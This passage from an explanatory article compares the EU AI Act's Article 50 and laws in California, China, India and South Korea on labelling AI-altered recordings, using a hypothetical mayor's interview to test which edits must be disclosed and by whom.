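A disclosed edit can help a liar too, because the mayor could cite a bare "Made with AI" label to disown the whole interview. A notice that names the repaired word and links to the original audio makes that much harder.

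## Which edits must be disclosed by law?

The European Union, California, China, India and South Korea all have laws on disclosing AI-made or AI-altered recordings, but none requires disclosure of every edit. The laws differ in which changes they treat as routine and who must tell the audience. A broadcaster that resynthesises a word in an interview may itself have to label the clip under EU or Chinese rules, while California and South Korea put the duty on the companies that supply the software.

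### The EU's two duties

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places one duty on tool makers and another on the people who use their tools. Article 50(2) requires companies whose systems generate or manipulate sound, pictures, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and detect. This duty could apply to narrow products such as voice cloners, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

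Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that resemble something real, such as a person, place or event, and that someone could wrongly take as "authentic or truthful".

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special software, so a publisher can't rely on the tool maker's hidden mark. The guidelines are the most detailed reading available, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

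Publishers' duties began on 2 August 2026. Makers of tools already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, and Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* (2026) confirms that the delay covered nothing else. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, so *Roadrunner* can keep streaming without one.

Article 50 requires that the audience get the information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure", so a correction notice published afterwards comes too late.

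### Where routine editing ends

Tool makers don't have to mark output when the system only assists with standard editing, or when it does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Its examples of exempt changes include noise reduction, minor cropping, colour correction, red-eye removal and sharpening. Tool makers must mark changes such as replacing a face, altering a person's body shape or skin colour, and synthesising realistic speech in a specific person's voice.

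By that list, the tool that altered the portrait of Alex Pretti, giving him broader shoulders and more tanned skin, would have had to mark its output. The sharpened frame of Pretti's last moments is harder to classify, because sharpening is listed as exempt. The Commission's general test is whether a change affects the content's meaning, style or intent. An edit that produces a headless agent does, so it would not be exempt, but a tool maker who consulted only the examples could miss that.

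The test is also hard for software to apply. The same program may both remove a hum and clone a voice, and the Commission exempts the minor edits rather than the whole program. The program would therefore have to determine at export how each edit affected the meaning. A cautious company will mark everything, and platforms may then label an interview "Made with AI" when somebody only cleaned up its sound.

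Whether a publisher must disclose an edited clip depends on whether it is a deepfake. A clip can be a deepfake even if nobody meant to deceive. The Commission tells publishers to judge the clip as a whole and to consider everyone likely to encounter it, including children and people who know little about AI. Changes that matter little to the clip's authenticity don't make it a deepfake. For example, AI may adjust the volume and reduce the noise in a radio broadcast, as long as neither the speakers' words nor "their way of speaking" changes. The law therefore also covers changes to a speaker's tone of voice.

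The Commission is also stricter with journalism than with advertising. An advertiser can usually replace a background for aesthetic reasons without creating a deepfake, but substantial AI editing of the background in a news picture may affect whether people can trust the picture. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects legal uncertainty to last until regulators start deciding cases, because whether an edit is a deepfake or ordinary editing depends on the facts of each case.

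### Does an editor's approval count?

Article 50(4) exempts publishers from labelling AI-generated text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption does not cover altered recordings, and the rule on deepfakes has no equivalent.

A newsroom may therefore publish an AI-written report about the clinic without a label once an editor has properly checked it, but it must label a deepfaked sentence in the mayor's voice even if an editor approved it. This difference is reasonable because readers of an article rely on the newsroom's account of events, while listeners take a recording as evidence of what the mayor said. Editors also approve most of the silent edits that publishers make, so the rule would cover few of those edits if it exempted approved recordings.

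Review is still useful because an editor can compare the cleaned-up sound with the original to establish that the speaker's words and manner are unchanged, which is the best evidence that the clip is not a deepfake.

### Films, private posts and other people's edits

The maker of a deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work need only disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in a programme description or the credits. This lighter rule would probably cover the altered wedding in *Together* because the film is fiction.

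*Roadrunner* probably wouldn't qualify for Article 50's lighter labelling rule for evidently creative works if it were made today. The Commission accepts that some documentaries may be evidently creative, but it applies the ordinary labelling rule to deepfakes that are both informative and creative. It also excludes content from the lighter rule if its nature is unclear to the audience. The White House called its altered arrest photograph a meme, but that defence would be weak under Article 50 because the photograph looked like a news picture.

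The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, and the Commission's examples include individuals who post deepfakes on social media. According to Garina, the draft guidelines had leaned against exempting public-interest deepfakes. If a private person sharpened the Pretti frame as a hobby, they would not have to label it in the EU, even though the picture reached the US Senate. The people who made a professor appear to advertise probiotics were presumably doing it for money, so the duty would cover them, but enforcing it would require identifying them.

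Broadcasters and platforms that only pass on other people's AI content aren't covered either. MS NOW could have argued this about the Pretti portrait, which somebody else had altered. The Commission strongly encourages such organisations to preserve existing labels, and other laws or professional codes may require them to add their own. YouTube's processing of Shorts is different because the platform ran the software itself, but light sharpening would probably count as a minor change.

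The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create. It lists prominent marking of deceptive media as one way to do so. This measure covers media altered with any tool, which would include the *Panorama* splice, but the Act does not require platforms to label every such clip.

### Icons and spoken notices

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, sets out how to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate in July. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof.

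The EU transparency code for AI-generated content had 190 signatories, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). They include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as tool makers, and Lufthansa, Bulgari and the picture agency Getty Images as users.

The code offers three free icons: "AI generated" for fully generated material, "AI modified" for altered material, and a plain "AI" icon that leaves room for the publisher's own text. People in user tests found the versions with words clearer. "AI modified" suits the mayor's interview much better than "Made with AI" because it implies that an original exists.

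The code encourages publishers to add to the label what changed, for example that software altered a face, but does not require it. A broadcaster could meet the minimum with an icon that doesn't show viewers which of the mayor's words are real.

For video, signatories to the code must show the label at the start, after interruptions such as advertisements and, where possible, at regular intervals. The code also encourages them to show it during the altered part. For sound alone, they must put a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning of the deepfake, with reminders in longer programmes where appropriate. If the listener has a screen, a visual label must appear there too. A podcaster who used a synthetic voice to change "7.4%" to "4.7%" could not comply just by adding a line to the episode notes.

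### The mayor's six edits

The table applies Article 50 to a broadcaster in the EU that uses the mayor's sentence, "We did not close the clinic, um, because of cost", in a news report. "Clear" means that the Act or one of the Commission's examples settles the point. "Disputed" means that both sides have a good argument. No court has ruled on any of these questions.

| Edit | Must the tool maker mark the file? | Must the broadcaster label the clip? |
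|---|---|---|
| A. Remove a background hum | No, if the tool only filters (clear); disputed if it resynthesises speech | No, if the words and manner stay the same (clear) |
| B. Cut the "um" and its pause | No, if an editor cuts by hand (clear); disputed if AI does it | No, if an editor cuts by hand (clear); disputed if AI does it |
| C. Generate frames to hide that cut | Disputed | Disputed |
| D. Resynthesise a mispronounced "clinic" | Yes (clear) | Disputed in a story about the clinic; yes in one about the mayor's health (clear) |
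| E. Make the voice sound angry | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) |
| F. Delete "not" | No, if an editor cuts by hand (clear); yes, if AI does it (clear) | No, for a cut by hand (clear); disputed if generated frames hide it |

If edit A is made with a generative cleaner, it is hard to tell whether the tool maker is exempt. Noise reduction is on the Commission's exempt list, but standard editing is not supposed to generate new content, and a codec-based cleaner rebuilds the whole voice. The broadcaster's duty is easier to determine, because the radio example depends on what listeners hear.

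The better argument is that the Commission's exemption for automatic transition clips does not cover edit C. An ordinary transition shows viewers where one shot ends, but the frames in edit C make the mayor appear to speak without a break, and the missing pause affects the meaning.

For Edit D, the tool must mark the file because it synthesises a real person's voice, but the broadcaster's duty to disclose is less clear. The broadcaster can argue that the clip truthfully conveys what the mayor said. However, the Commission treats authenticity separately from truthfulness, and asks whether the content is what it purports to be in its source or creation. The mayor never produced that sound, so a careful broadcaster would label the clip.

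Edit F shows the largest gap. The Act regulates AI, so a broadcaster that removes "not" with an ordinary cut does not have to label the video under Article 50, even though the cut reverses the mayor's answer. If the broadcaster then uses AI to smooth the jump in the picture, the finished video becomes AI-manipulated content that falsely appears truthful, and the whole-clip test suggests it needs a label. The broadcaster could avoid that duty by leaving the jump visible or by using the sentence on radio, but defamation law and broadcasting rules would still apply.

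### Four other ways to assign the duty

The other four laws draw the line in different places.

| Law | What triggers a duty | Who carries it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | AI-generated content; for platforms, also provenance data showing substantial alteration by AI | Makers of large AI tools, large platforms, makers of recording devices | 2 August 2026, 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028 respectively |
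| China's labelling measures | Realistic generation, or editing that significantly changes a person's identity or the content | Tool services, platforms and people who post | 1 September 2025 |
| India's amended IT Rules | Realistic content that a computer made or altered, apart from routine good-faith edits | Tool services and platforms; users of large platforms must declare it | 20 February 2026 |
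| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI output that is hard to tell from reality | Companies that provide AI products or services | 22 January 2026 |

California's law regulates AI companies, large platforms and device makers, but does not require publishers to label anything. Companies whose generative tools have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the content those tools create. They must also offer users the option of a visible disclosure, which a broadcaster can decline. From 2027, large platforms must show users whether a file carries provenance data indicating AI generation or substantial alteration, and may not knowingly remove such data. New cameras and recorders sold from 2028 must be able to sign what they capture.

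China places disclosure duties on the widest range of parties. Its measures, which build on 2022 rules for synthetic media, require tool services to add metadata and visible or audible labels. People who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must check for metadata and label posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected AI-generated, depending on the evidence. The measures also forbid maliciously removing, forging or hiding labels. A broadcaster that made the mayor sound angry would almost certainly have to label the clip, but repairing a single word might not count as a significant change.

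India's government proposed its rules in October 2025 and put a revised version into force in February 2026, without the proposed requirement that labels fill at least 10% of the picture or the first 10% of a sound recording. The rules exempt routine or good-faith editing, including noise reduction, that does not materially alter the substance, context or meaning. Including "context" is useful for edits such as cutting the question from a clip. India's definition also covers content altered with any computer resource, so it could apply to edit F even without AI. The legal duty falls on the services, though, and a broadcaster's main obligation is to declare altered material when it posts on a large platform.

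South Korea's law applies to businesses that develop AI or provide AI products and services. Government guidance treats someone who uses a tool to make a film or video as a user, who has no duty to label it. A Korean newsroom that edited the mayor's voice with a commercial program would probably count as a user, so the duty to disclose would fall on the program's supplier.

### Enforcement so far

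As of early December 2026, no regulator seems to have announced a fine under Article 50. The publishers' duty has applied for four months, and the grace period for existing tools ended only on 2 December. National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Anyone who suspects a breach can file a complaint.

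Regulators will struggle to find undisclosed edits for the same reasons viewers do, so most cases will probably start with a complaint from the person recorded or from someone with another copy of the recording. Breaches by tool makers are easier to prove, because an official can generate a file with the tool and check for the required mark.

China has gone furthest in enforcing its rules. Its internet regulator has included unlabelled AI content in its clean-up campaigns since 2025. South Korea has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. In India, a platform that ignores the rules risks losing its legal protection for what users post. California's attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation.

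### Are the technical duties achievable?

The EU requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The code's drafters concede that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for most online content, so signatories must combine signed metadata with a watermark. Even so, platforms often strip metadata, and neural codecs erase many speech watermarks. The code exempts text of under 200 tokens from watermarking because watermarks in such short text are unreliable, but it has no similar exemption for half a second of speech. If an editor pastes the generated "clinic" into the original recording, there is very little generated sound to hold a mark.

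The Act requires tool makers to meet the standard only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The European Commission adds that nobody has to use a technique that does not yet exist or is not available. This makes the duty achievable but vague. Until there are common benchmarks, signatories may rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities may review. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work together, according to Reed Smith.

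Young and colleagues recommend raising legal requirements gradually as the methods improve, which seems sensible for tool makers. That doesn't justify delaying publishers' duty to disclose, because a caption or a spoken sentence requires no new technology.

The EU's marking duty covers a finished open-source editing program but not a bare model that someone else could build into one. A person who runs such a model at home may therefore get an unmarked file without anyone having broken Article 50.

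### Compelled labels and free speech

Labeling laws make publishers include words they would not have chosen, and experiments suggest that those words can make people less likely to believe accurate material. This raises a constitutional problem in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it.

A California law on deceptive election media required satirical deepfakes to carry a label in text as large as the largest text on the screen. In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in a case brought by the maker of a parody video with a synthetic Kamala Harris voice. He found that such a label could fill the screen and obscure the message. He initially left in place a requirement for spoken disclosure in audio-only recordings, but later ruled against the law on First Amendment grounds.

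Mandatory labels may still be lawful after the ruling, but their size and scope matter. American courts more readily uphold rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. Requiring toolmakers to embed hidden metadata comes close to that kind of rule, and California's AI Transparency Act lets users choose whether to add a visible label. A law that forced a newspaper or a satirist to put a government-worded warning on political speech would be harder to defend in court.

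EU law addresses the concern by imposing a lighter duty on art and satire and by limiting the label to the content's origin. The code's drafters state that disclosure is not meant to tell people whether content is trustworthy. The marks also need not identify who made the edit, which protects anonymous speakers. But audiences do read "AI" as a judgement on reliability, so a broadcaster that repaired one word still has a fair complaint if the law makes it use an icon with no explanation. The broadcaster can resolve much of that complaint by adding a sentence that names the changed word, which the code encourages but does not require.

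Companies raise a related objection, that people will stop noticing labels if there are too many. Meta signed the code but warned about a growing array of labels "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land (2026). Meta has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the concern is sound. It supports exempting edits such as filtering out a hum, but not changes to words or tone, which are rarer and matter more to listeners.
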